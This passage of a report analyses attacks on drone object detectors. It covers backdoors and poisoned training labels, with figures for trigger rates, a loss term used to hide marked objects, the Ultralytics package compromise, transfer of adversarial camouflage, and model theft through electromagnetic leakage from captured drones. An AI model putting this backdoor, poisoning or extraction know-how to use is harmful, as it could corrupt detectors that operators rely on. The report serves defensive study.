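| Person missed when the umbrella was not in the trigger position | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| mAP on ordinary images, clean model | 68.9% | 67.7% |
| mAP on ordinary images, model with backdoor | 68.6% | 67.8% |

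The largest fall in mAP in either version was 0.9 percentage points, too small for a routine accuracy test to reveal the backdoor.

The attack became reliable once the poisoned share exceeded about 0.9 per cent, which would be 45,000 frames in a collection of 5 million. Zhao and colleagues also relabelled every matching pair they found, so no correctly labelled example contradicted the false ones. An annotator who handled only a small part of the collection couldn't do that. The camera was between 1 and 17 metres from the person, and the tests included no aerial footage or military vehicles. Even without poisoning, an open umbrella would hide most of the person from a camera directly overhead.

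TNO's results are much less encouraging for an attacker. Liezenga and colleagues used 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a patch to some of the training images and relabelled the objects in them as "military truck". With 20 per cent of the images poisoned, the trigger worked at most 10 per cent of the time on YOLOv10. The best result was 52 per cent on YOLOv3, but it required poisoning 40 per cent of the images, which cut the F1 score on clean images from 94.2 to 71.5 per cent. A developer would probably notice such a drop. The models also mistook many unmarked vehicles for trucks, so the patch may not have caused all the apparent successes.

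The two attacks had different aims, which may explain much of the gap. TNO's patch sat in a corner of the picture and had to change the class of every object, while the umbrella affected only the person beneath it. TNO also had about one-eightieth as many images.

An attacker who controls the training program can plant a backdoor more reliably. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, added a penalty that grows when the detector correctly recognises a marked object:

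penalty = −log(1 − p)

Here p rises from 0 to 1 with the detector's confidence in the object's true class. The penalty is about 0.7 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.99, so training teaches the detector not to recognise marked objects. This method hid 66 to 69 per cent of signs from YOLOv5 in photographs of real traffic signs with a blue square as the trigger. Only deleting the labels hid 20 to 36 per cent.

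Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoning data alone is unreliable against detectors, but their own results include an exception. Changing labels alone worked better than their method when the goal was to make YOLOv5 assign the wrong class to a sign. Zhao's umbrella also hid people almost every time without the attacker controlling training, perhaps because it is a large object that the detector already recognises.

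Trigger size matters even more when the camera is on a drone. The blue square was a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side, and the researchers discarded triggers smaller than four pixels. With the example camera used earlier for patches, a truck three metres high is only ten pixels high at 1,000 metres after the frame is shrunk. A trigger of the same proportions would cover one pixel at that distance and reach four pixels only at 250 metres, when a Hornet has usually already locked on.

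The trigger's position can matter too. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with a trigger in one corner of the picture. When they moved the trigger elsewhere, the attack succeeded only about 4 per cent of the time on average. They made their backdoor more dependable by training with images of a mug at many sizes, positions and angles. An attacker who wants a trigger to work throughout a drone's approach would need similar variety in the poisoned images.

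### Staged scenes on the battlefield

In war, the opponent controls much of what a drone films, and some of that footage will train the next model. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary could put patches on vehicles or buildings it expects the other side to film. Their experiment used digital patches and also changed the labels, but an army that stages a scene controls only the image. If the other side's annotator sees a tank with a strange mark and labels it "tank", the model learns that tanks can carry that mark, and the deception becomes less effective.

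The opponent would therefore usually need the annotator to make a mistake, such as labelling a convincing decoy as a real tank or overlooking a well-hidden vehicle, which training would then treat as background. Automatic labelling could make this easier. If an existing detector proposes the labels and people check only a sample, a pattern that fools the detector could also leave vehicles unlabelled in the next training set. These possibilities follow from how detectors learn, but nobody has demonstrated them with staged battlefield footage.

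One laboratory method works even when every label is correct. The attacker puts the trigger on empty background in many training images, so the model learns to associate the trigger with empty background. The trained model can then miss an object that carries the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues used COCO images to retest this method, which another team had published in 2023. It hid 32 to 38 per cent of objects, depending on the detector. When they varied the trigger's size during training, the rate rose to between 55 and 80 per cent, but the detectors' mAP fell by 2 to 12 percentage points.

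An army could in principle create such images by leaving markers on empty ground, but the enemy's drones would have to film the markers often, and the enemy's developers would have to keep the footage. In the laboratory, the researchers pasted the triggers into images they chose. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can learn the triggers, but it doesn't test whether an army could plant them this way.

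Staged poisoning is hypothetical for now. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* is a policy proposal to corrupt an adversary's training data so that its drones misidentify US vehicles. Breaking Defense reported that Jennifer Swanson, a US Army official responsible for software acquisition, warned a conference of the same threat to American systems but said, "I don't think our data is poisoned now." There is no public evidence that either side in Ukraine has poisoned the other's models with staged scenes.

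### The Ultralytics compromise

Attacks through the software supply chain are better proven. Ultralytics publishes YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and a Python package that developers use to train and run detectors. In December 2024, an attacker inserted malicious code into four releases of that package. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* puts the package's total downloads at almost 60 million, a figure that covers all releases, not just the malicious ones.

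The attacker exploited the automated system that built the Ultralytics package, so the published version contained code that was not in the project's public source. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious release was available for about 12 hours and its replacement, also malicious, for one hour. Two days later, the attacker published two more releases directly.

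Malicious code in the compromised Ultralytics Python package downloaded XMRig, which uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*). The attack was not aimed at drone perception, but code running on a developer's training computer could also change labels or model files there if it had sufficient permissions.

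The mining program helped expose the attack. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, writes that one user reported processor use jumping to 100 per cent, while others noticed that the published code differed from the source. A program that quietly altered a few labels would not have caused such a spike. Developers whose software specified an older, verified version would not have installed the malicious releases automatically.

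### Signatures, provenance and trigger searches

A digital signature protects a model file after the developer has approved it. The developer's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The vehicle recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key. The vehicle can store this public key, so the check works without a connection. If someone replaces or alters the file on the way to the vehicle, the check fails, unless the attacker has the secret key or can change the software that does the checking.

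A signature does not show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. Compressing the model creates a new file with different weights, so the developer has to test and sign the compressed version. The original model's signature does not protect against tampering during compression.

Provenance records show where a file came from and how the developer built it. They helped investigators of the Ultralytics attack but did not prevent it. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from PyPI, the public index that distributed the package, explains that the first two malicious releases came through the project's normal build system. Their provenance records were therefore genuine, so investigators knew to look for the fault in the source code or the build. For the other two releases, the attacker used an old access token that the project had not revoked. Those releases lacked provenance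 records, but installation tools did not yet check for them.

An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) calls for provenance standards for the training data of any AI model used in defence. Such standards would make it harder to add images from an unknown source to the training data. They would not expose a staged scene, because the provenance record would correctly show that a friendly drone had filmed it on a combat flight.

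Developers can also check the images or the finished model for signs of poisoning. Liezenga and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct ordinary pictures, then looked for areas that it reconstructed badly. On the military vehicle pictures, this method rated a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 94 per cent of the time. But it looks for visible patches, so it would miss an attack that changes only the labels.

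Zhao and colleagues tried to find their own backdoor with Detector Cleanse, a method that adds features from other objects to an image and measures how the detector's scores change. It flagged about 17 per cent of the test images for the stop-sign version and 3 per cent for the version with deleted labels. They also claim that the backdoor evades DJANGO, which searches for a small trigger pattern. They argue that an arrangement of two objects is not such a pattern, but they give no measured detection rate. None of the methods they tried compares the training labels with the images. An independent detector might have exposed the attack by finding hundreds of unlabelled people under umbrellas.

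Retraining on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Dunnett and colleagues continued training their altered models on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the trigger still hid more than 40 per cent of marked objects. A larger clean set might work better, but a developer who doubts their existing data may not have one.

### Compared with painting a truck

A truck crew needs only paint and access to its own vehicle to apply an adversarial pattern, and can change it within a day. To poison a model through its training data, an attacker has to influence many images or labels, then wait for the developer to train, test and distribute a new version. Replacing the model file at installation is faster, but requires access to the opponent's computers or vehicles.

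A crew that paints its trucks can see whether they survive more often, while someone who plants false data may never learn whether the developer used it or whether the backdoor survived later training. However, a successful backdoor affects every drone that runs the model, and the attacker can choose a trigger that looks ordinary to people. Those advantages could justify a long intelligence operation against a major supplier, but a backdoor offers little to a unit that has to move trucks next week.

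## Who could attack, and what they would need to know

Attackers who could target a drone's vision range from a truck crew with paint to an intelligence service with an agent inside a drone company. The table grades them by what they know about the model, what they can reach, how they learn whether an attempt worked, and what resources they have.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Access | Feedback | Means | Realistic attacks |
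|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with paint | General advice and rumours about enemy drones | Its own vehicles and positions | Which vehicles the drones hit | Paint, tarpaulins, decoys | Unusual paint schemes, decoys, copies of a pattern that someone else computed |
| Skilled individual with open models | Every detail of public detectors | A computer, a printer, a car | Millions of scored trials on public detectors | Home equipment | Computed patterns that may transfer to a secret detector |
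| Military laboratory with captured drones | The drone's hardware and software, perhaps its model | Damaged or working drones | Trials on the drone's own camera and software | Test ranges, electronics laboratories, large computers | Patterns fitted to one type of drone, attacks on its tracker, gimbal or camera |
| State with access to suppliers | Training data and models, perhaps before they enter service | Developers' staff, servers and updates | Good for as long as the access lasts | Intelligence services and years of time | All of the above, plus poisoning, backdoors and replaced model files |

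These attackers can also work together. A laboratory can compute a pattern and send the design to transport units, whose crews then only have to paint it. A state that steals a model from its developer can give the laboratory full knowledge of the model without capturing a drone.

### Units and individuals

A unit working alone learns slowly. Suppose that drones hit 20 per cent of its plain trucks in a month and that a new paint scheme would halve the losses. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the unit would need this many trucks in each group:

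7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

The factor 7.84 comes from the two percentages chosen for the test. Few units have 400 trucks to compare, and routes, weather and enemy software would change during the month. Crews may therefore adopt a scheme after a few lucky journeys, so the scheme's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

An individual with open models gets feedback much faster. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes noRecognition, a project by security professional Bill Swearingen. His software generates a pattern, tests it on a detector and changes it if the detector still recognises the object. Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests in a year, or roughly one every second. He also claims his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he has tried.

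In August 2026, Swearingen presented the project's first public test at the Def Con security conference. He and the video producer Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and driven it past a Flock surveillance camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch. This is the maker's own assessment, and TechSpot gives no detection rate, distance or comparison with an ordinary colourful wrap. The comparison matters because random colours alone accounted for much of the effect in Woo and Lee's tests.

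The Berlin artist Simon Weckert used a similar process of automated trial and error to design a patterned shirt, which he tested on a YOLO detector (PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* (2026)). One person can evidently compute such patterns with modest equipment. But that person could not test the pattern on a military drone's detector and would have to rely on it transferring from another detector.

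### Why patterns transfer, and why they often fail

Retraining a public detector for military use usually preserves much of what it has learned, especially in the early layers, which respond to edges, colours and textures. A pattern that disrupts these layers in the public model may therefore also disrupt them in the secret military version.

For a small change to the image, the effect on the secret model is approximately

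drop in score ≈ size of the change × sensitivity of the model × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the change that would lower the secret model's score fastest and the change that the attacker computed on the substitute. The whole effect transfers when θ is zero, as it is if the models are identical, and none of it transfers when θ is 90 degrees.

A pattern can transfer partially and still fail to hide anything. Suppose a pattern lowers a truck's score on the substitute from 0.8 to 0.2. If the secret model is equally sensitive and cos θ is 0.4, the truck's score on that model falls by only 0.24, to 0.56. With a threshold of 0.5, the substitute misses the truck but the drone still detects it. The formula is only a rough guide because real patches make large changes.

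An adversarial pattern designed against a substitute model is less likely to work on the drone's secret model if the two differ in design. YOLO detectors process an image in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then examines each one. Transformer detectors compare distant parts of the image with each other. Retraining on battlefield footage also changes the classes, backgrounds and object sizes the model has learned. The pattern may therefore exploit a quirk of the substitute that the secret model never had or lost in retraining.

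### Measured transfer rates

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, computed patterns for clothing that hide pedestrians from elevated cameras. They then tested the patterns on detectors for which they had not computed them:

| Pattern computed on | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR, a transformer detector | 16–62% |
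| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74–75% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv8, smallest version | 36% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv10, smallest version | 33% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv12, smallest version | 8% |

The last three rows give the share of people the detector missed, calculated from the published recall. An attack that works on one YOLO model may not work on another. The YOLOv2 pattern hardly affected YOLOv12, which uses attention, a mechanism typical of transformers.

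The paper gives conflicting figures for Faster R-CNN. Its main comparison reports success rates of 4 to 30 per cent, but another table reports 77 to 79 per cent for the new YOLOv2 pattern. That table also includes seven earlier patterns computed on YOLOv2, which succeeded 20 to 30 per cent of the time at the usual standard for a correct box. Plain and random patterns succeeded about 6 per cent of the time. The results for the earlier patterns support the lower range.

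*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) makes the opposite claim, reporting strong transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. Computing a pattern on several models at once can improve transfer, because the pattern then cannot depend on the quirks of one model. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the most effective pair was YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

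Several teams report that attacks transfer substantially between models of the same family. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, report an average success rate of 78.86 per cent against YOLOv8 models and more than 65 per cent when they moved patterns between versions of YOLOv8. The camouflage patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) lowered average precision by a mean of about 0.37 across YOLO models, compared with reference patterns.

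Attacks transfer much less well from models that do a different task. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches computed for image classifiers, which give the whole picture one label, lowered the mean average precision (mAP) of the object detector YOLOv8 only from 36.7 to 33.4 per cent. Adding visual noise lowered it to 15.9 per cent, but noise alone would also have hurt the detector.

All the detectors that Huang and colleagues tested were trained on the same public dataset, COCO. A detector retrained on battlefield footage has less in common with a public one, so the rates in the table probably overstate how well an attack would work for someone who has never seen the drone's model.

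### What partial knowledge is worth

In a 2022 study for RAND, a US research organisation, titled *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when the attacker has less information. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. The classifier labelled 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

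| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and network design | 10% | 63 |
| Network design only | 15% | 58 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

An attacker who knew neither still achieved most of the effect. But the experiment made the attack easier, because this attacker could change every pixel directly and wrongly guessed a design that was still a similar kind of network. The RAND team also suspects that the attacker's own model turned out much like the target because CIFAR-10 is so uniform. The larger losses when attacks move between detector families better indicate how much it helps to know what a drone runs.

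### What a captured drone reveals

Even a wrecked drone can help an attacker narrow down which vision model it used. Ukrainian intelligence identified the V2U's processor, and CSIS names its detector as YOLOv5. With that information, an attacker can choose a substitute model from the same family and simulate the right camera and image size. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites an attack in which timing measurements on a shared processor made copying a model up to 5.8 times more effective than a blind attempt. The input image's dimensions were the most useful information.

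A working drone also provides feedback. A laboratory can show the drone's camera pictures of painted trucks and see which ones the software marks or follows. If the laboratory can also read the software's confidence scores, finding a pattern that fools the detector becomes much easier, because a small drop in the score indicates progress before the detector fails completely. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only such scores. It strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and also had a substantial effect on a transformer detector.

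The laboratory can also record many inputs and outputs and train its own model to give the same answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls this model extraction and notes that it requires neither the original model's parameters nor its training data. The attacker knows all the copy's parameters and can use them to compute patterns, as in a white-box attack. How well these patterns work on the drone depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

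If the laboratory can read the model file itself, it can mount a true white-box attack. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely available tools can unpack phone apps and expose the models inside. A weapon may be better protected than an app, but if every drone in a fleet carries the same model, extracting it from one drone exposes the whole fleet.

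Even if the model remains secret, attackers who capture a drone can use its gimbal and camera in a laboratory to prepare the sound and radio attacks described earlier.

### Recovering a model from a small processor

A processor gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it is handling. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these signals to recover part of a neural network from two Nvidia boards, including the Jetson Orin Nano that Scaleout flew. Their target was a version of EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of parameters.

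| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Layers recovered | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Time to collect and align the signals | 11–12 days | 2 days |
| Further computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The attack requires a working target device, an identical board to prepare on, and the freedom to open the device and place probes inside. The attacker must also know the network's design and observe the processor while it handles a very large number of known images. For 8-bit weights, the attacker must also be able to choose those images.

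The same group has shown one way an attacker could learn a network's design. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) could easily tell apart 15 common network designs using the signals of a Jetson Nano. That helps if the drone uses a standard design, but working out an unfamiliar design is harder than matching a known one.

Recovering a whole detector would take much longer. The smallest YOLOv8 has about three million parameters. At six minutes per parameter, one computer would need 34 years, though a thousand working in parallel would need less than two weeks. This estimate assumes that the weights are 16-bit and that every layer is as easy to attack as the first two.

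For 8-bit weights, the attack becomes harder after the first layer because each signal depends on four weights at once, so the attacker must consider 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations instead of 256 values. Quantisation therefore also makes a model harder to steal this way. Horvath and colleagues suggest shortcuts but have not shown that these work in deeper layers. They think full recovery is beyond their own resources but not those of a well-funded company or state.

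Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advises users to prevent physical access. A manufacturer of attack drones cannot follow that advice, because some of its drones will come down in enemy territory more or less intact.

### What encryption and erasure can prevent

If the model file on the drone's storage chip is encrypted, someone who copies the chip can't read the file without the key. But a drone that works without a communications link has to decrypt its own model, so it must carry the key or some means of producing it. A protected area of the processor can make the key hard to extract.

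Encrypting the stored model file doesn't conceal the model's behaviour, because a laboratory can still show the drone pictures once it is running and record its responses. It also doesn't stop the electromagnetic attack, because the processor must calculate with the decrypted weights.

Erasing the model's encryption key is faster than erasing the model and has the same effect if no other copy of the key exists. An operator can't send an erase command through a jammed link. An automatic trigger, such as a crash sensor or a timer, works without a link, but it could fire too early or lose power before it acts. Developers can instead keep the key only in memory that loses its contents without power. The drone would lose the key if its battery connection broke, but also if its power failed briefly in flight. A drone captured with its power on would still have the key.

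Neither measure hides the camera or the type of processor, and neither helps if the model has already leaked from the developer. They also can't stop an attacker from using a public detector as a substitute for the model.

After a suspected loss, the developer can switch to another model. To test one way of preparing spares, Zhang and colleagues at RAND divided the CIFAR-10 training data into three parts and trained a model on each. These models were 10 to 12 per cent accurate under a black-box attack. A single model trained on all the data was 18 per cent accurate under the same attack and 8 per cent accurate when the attacker knew it completely. Dividing the data therefore removed most of the accuracy that secrecy had preserved.

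### RAND's case that hiding is harder than it looks

The same RAND study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic papers imply. Zhang and colleagues accept that an attacker can compute an effective pattern without knowing the model, but they have doubts about its use in the field.

Researchers attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at altitudes of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patches were white-box attacks on three detectors, and in digital tests they had cut detection to almost zero. Outdoors, they sometimes caused a detector to identify the Jeep as two objects, but they stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team concluded that patches against distant surveillance aircraft might have to be as large as football fields, and that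 a moving vehicle could not carry an effective one.

RAND also counts on the many frames in a video. Even if a patch succeeds in 99 per cent of independent frames, at 30 frames a second the detector still finds the vehicle on average once every

1 ÷ (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds

RAND also argues that cheaper methods can work better than computed attacks, and that defenders have countermeasures. In tests on speaker recognition, reducing the recording's sampling rate cut accuracy from 82 to 32 per cent, while a computed attack cut it only to 70 per cent. Defenders can retrain a model to recover lost accuracy. Simulated metal reflectors lowered a radar detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining brought it back to 56. Defenders could also combine camera images with radar, which printed patterns do not affect.

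The Jeep trial has its own weaknesses. None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often mistook the unpatched Jeep for a building. The team gives no detection rates by altitude, so the 30-metre limit is an observation from one trial.

### How well RAND's argument has held up

Later experiments have not overturned the argument about distance. Du and colleagues' roof patches worked from 60 metres in some conditions, twice RAND's limit, while the FlyTrap umbrella deceived commercial drones of unknown design from at most 12 metres. In physical trials, Huang and colleagues filmed people from 5 to 30 metres away. All of these distances are far shorter than the Hornet's usual lock-on range of 300 to 500 metres.

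The football fields, however, come from a RAND scenario that included surveillance from as far away as 250 kilometres, whereas an attack drone has to come close. By the same scaling as for the umbrella, a one-metre pattern that works at 30 metres would have to be ten metres wide and high to work at 300 metres, which is still larger than the side of a truck. A pattern that starts working only at 30 metres has about half a second to take effect before a drone diving at 200 kilometres an hour hits the truck.

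The argument about video looks weaker now. RAND assumed that failures in successive frames are unrelated, but Huang and colleagues deliberately computed patterns that cause unbroken runs of failures. They tested the effect on several trackers in simulation:

| Tracker | Longest loss without pattern | Longest loss with pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT, which relies on a detector | 10 frames | 74 frames |
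| ByteTrack, which relies on a detector | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| SiamRPN++, which matches a template | 6 frames | 8 frames |

Seventy-four frames last about two and a half seconds at 30 frames a second, which is long enough to matter in a short dive. But the pattern hardly affected the template tracker, which supports the earlier conclusion that hiding a vehicle from the detector does little after lock-on.

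RAND's reliance on several sensors and human reviewers also suits small attack drones poorly, because they have few sensors and unreliable links. Retraining is still possible, but only after someone notices the failures. The striped Russian trucks of 2026 show that crews will paint moving vehicles, whether or not the paint works.

RAND's scepticism therefore remains well founded for patches at long range, but is less reassuring about a detector on a small drone nearby. The study leaves out decoys and digital access to the system, so it does not rule out attacks that use false targets, backdoors or altered model files.

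### Chinese and Russian research

Chinese universities publish openly on these attacks. Li and colleagues at Beijing Institute of Technology computed patches that make the YOLOv8 object detector miss aircraft or report false ones. Their abstract presents the work as a way to evaluate and protect civilian low-altitude systems, such as inspection and delivery drones. It describes experiments on the MAR20 image collection and mentions no printed patches or flight tests. The success rate of almost 79 per cent therefore shows skill in computing patches, but it is weak evidence that the patches would hide aircraft outdoors.

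A more elaborate Chinese project is CephCam, a camouflage system inspired by how octopuses and cuttlefish change colour. Cameras record the surroundings, software computes a pattern that matches the background while confusing detectors, and screens on the vehicle display it. Researchers at Tsinghua and Peking universities published the study in *Nature Communications* on 26 October 2026, and Antipov (2026) summarises it in *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* ("Invisible to people and AI").

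The researchers tested the patterns on pictures of cars in six environments, including forest, desert and snow. In a search experiment, 112 people made fewer correct detections and responded more slowly with CephCam than with the strongest alternatives. A pattern computed on one detector worked less well on others, but computing it on several detectors improved the result, as in the other transfer studies.

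The physical prototype was a 1:12 scale model of a Land Rover with three OLED screens. An external server with ten graphics cards did the heavy computation. A military version would need much larger screens that withstand mud and vibration, and either a powerful onboard computer or a data link to a server. The screens would also give off heat that a thermal camera might detect. Antipov describes a research prototype, not a system in service with the Chinese armed forces.

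The evidence already described for Russia comes from practice rather than laboratories: tyres on aircraft wings, painted trucks and a state-backed service that prepares battlefield footage for training AI. These examples show that Russia is interested in machine vision and willing to experiment, but not that a Russian laboratory has computed patterns against Ukrainian detectors. Publications are a poor measure of military capability in either country, because a university can publish an attack that no army uses, and a military laboratory with a captured Hornet would have good reason to keep a successful pattern secret.

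## How operating without a connection changes the risk

A pattern that fools a drone's detector works the same way whether or not the drone has a radio link. The link affects whether anyone catches the mistake, whether the developer hears about it, and how soon a corrected model reaches the other drones. An attacker can also target the link itself. The table compares three levels of connection for one task, finding a military truck on a road and striking it.

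| | Steady link | Intermittent link | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a detection | An operator, and possibly a larger model on a server | An operator while the link lasts, then only the onboard model | Only the onboard model |
| What is logged | Video and detections, stored on the ground | Fragments sent during contact, and the rest if the drone returns | Only what the drone stores, which is usually lost in a strike |
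| How fast a fix arrives | Minutes for a new instruction to operators, days for a retrained model | At the next good contact or landing | When someone reloads the drone before launch |
| What an attacker can reach | Scene, sensors, radio link, video feed, servers and updates | The same, but the link only during contact | Scene and sensors in flight, model files before launch, wreckage afterwards |

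Many drones pass through all three columns in a single flight.

### No second opinion

An operator who watches the video can reject a false detection, such as a decoy or a civilian lorry, and may spot a painted truck that the detector missed. A larger model on a server can also catch some of these errors. United24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports that Ukraine's Vezha software looks for targets in drone video from about 50,000 streams and helps find thousands of potential targets a month. But a link doesn't guarantee such a check. CSIS's 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that people still did most of the analysis. The Vezha team used its later, more demanding analysis only for difficult footage, such as low-resolution video.

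A second model helps only if it detects objects that the first one misses. Suppose the onboard model misses 40 per cent of painted trucks and the server's model misses 30 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent of the trucks. If the server's model misses only trucks that the onboard model also misses, both miss 30 per cent. Training both models on the same footage makes shared errors more likely.

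When the link is too weak for video, a drone can send small cut-outs of whatever it has detected. A greyscale cut-out of 64 by 64 pixels holds about 33 kilobits and takes 3.3 seconds to send at 10 kilobits a second. At that rate, an uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would take 83 minutes. A person who reviews the cut-outs can reject false detections but will never see a truck that the detector missed, because the drone sends no cut-out of it. The review therefore offers little protection against patterns that hide vehicles.

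The value of human review also depends on how long the vehicle can wait. Bedrock Ocean Exploration, a US company, now runs target recognition on its underwater survey vehicles with real-time human review, according to a press release in Seapower Magazine, *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026). A survey vehicle can go back to a doubtful object on the seabed, but an aerial drone diving at a target cannot go back to check it.

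Even with a steady link, the operator may see events too late. CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds on the small drones that pilots steer by live video. With a three-second delay, a drone diving at 200 kilometres an hour would be 167 metres ahead of the position shown in its video. At that speed, a Hornet that locks on at 300 metres hits its target about 5.4 seconds later. After the delay, the operator would have 2.4 seconds to notice a mistake and react, so human review is most useful before lock-on.

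### Failures that leave no record

A strike drone destroys its own storage when it hits its target and usually ends up in enemy territory when it misses. Without a link, the developer learns only that the drone didn't come back, which is expected even when the strike succeeds.

The developer may still notice that fewer attacks succeed, but that takes time. Suppose a new paint scheme lowers the success rate from 75 to 60 per cent. With the same statistical standard as in the earlier example of a truck crew testing its paint, the developer would need this many sorties from before the change and as many from after it:

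7.84 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.75 − 0.6)² ≈ 149

At 40 sorties a day, the developer would have enough results after about four days if every outcome were known. If reconnaissance confirmed only one outcome in four, it would take 15 days. The developer would then know that something had changed, but not whether the cause was paint, weather, a new jammer or better-placed men with shotguns. A minute of video showing an unmarked truck in plain view would narrow down the cause much faster.

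Missing recordings also affect the next model. Developers can train it on footage from connected drones but not on the last moments of disconnected ones, so the training flights differ from the ones that failed. CSIS describes onboard systems that learn from each operation, but a one-way drone can contribute to this only if somebody receives its data.

The US military has recognised this problem. In *Arize Ai*, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, sets out its requirements for updating models. These include retraining models, monitoring them after deployment and getting data off the vehicles. The DIU gives "adversarial activity" as one of the reasons.

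A drone without a link can still leave evidence if it comes home or if something else, such as a reconnaissance drone, records the attack. Photographs of the striped Russian trucks reached social media, so developers could learn about the paint without data from a strike drone, though a photograph can't show whether the paint works. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that it wants to build a drone that flies out in radio silence, drops a bomb, returns and lands. Such a drone could bring back a full recording, including any mistakes it made.

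### How long a fix takes

Until a corrected model reaches the drones, every sortie flies with the old weakness. A simple estimate is

affected sorties = sorties per day × (days to notice + days to retrain + days to install)

In an illustrative case, a force flies 40 sorties a day. If it takes one day to notice a problem with its vision model, four to retrain the model and one to install the new version, it flies 40 × (1 + 4 + 1) = 240 sorties before the fix is in place. If poor links mean it takes seven days to notice the problem and five to install the new model, the total rises to 40 × (7 + 4 + 5) = 640.

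Halving the training time would save only 80 of the 640 sorties, but noticing the problem in one day instead of seven would save 240. Installation can take five days because units use up their stock first, and 200 drones last five days at this rate if nobody opens the crates to update them. If crews updated the drones steadily over those five days, about 540 sorties would be affected instead of 640.

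Most of these 640 sorties might still succeed, even though they are flown with a vulnerable model. If 30 per cent of the trucks carried the pattern and it defeated half of the attacks on them, the slower response would cause 640 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 96 attacks to fail.

Project AMMO, a US Navy and DIU programme for underwater mine-hunting vehicles, has the best-documented military update cycle. Its models recognise objects in sonar and camera images. DIU signed up five companies in the autumn of 2022, ExecutiveBiz reports. According to Verdict, DIU found that the time needed for an update fell from six months to a few days.

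One of the five, the software company Domino Data Lab, gives a more detailed account in *Mean time to effect* (2026). The time needed to retrain a model fell from 12 months to six days, and the time needed to get the new model onto the vehicles fell from six months to six days. Some of the old delay was unrelated to AI. The Navy had tied software updates to hardware maintenance, so a vehicle had to return to the surface before it could get a new model. The project separated the two schedules.

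Domino calls this a six-day update cycle, but its two steps would take 12 days if one follows the other. If noticing the problem took one more day, a force flying 40 sorties a day would fly 520 affected sorties over those 13 days. Domino does not say how long it takes to notice a failure or how accurate the updated models are. Its software monitors models in the field and sends them corrections, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), which had no comment from the Navy.

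Another vendor, Striveworks (2026), claims even faster updates, saying it delivered retrained models within hours during a Navy demonstration on several vessels. Its press release contains no accuracy figures either. These projects make it credible that a well-organised force can retrain and distribute a model within days, but a mine-hunting vehicle normally comes back with its data, unlike an attack drone.

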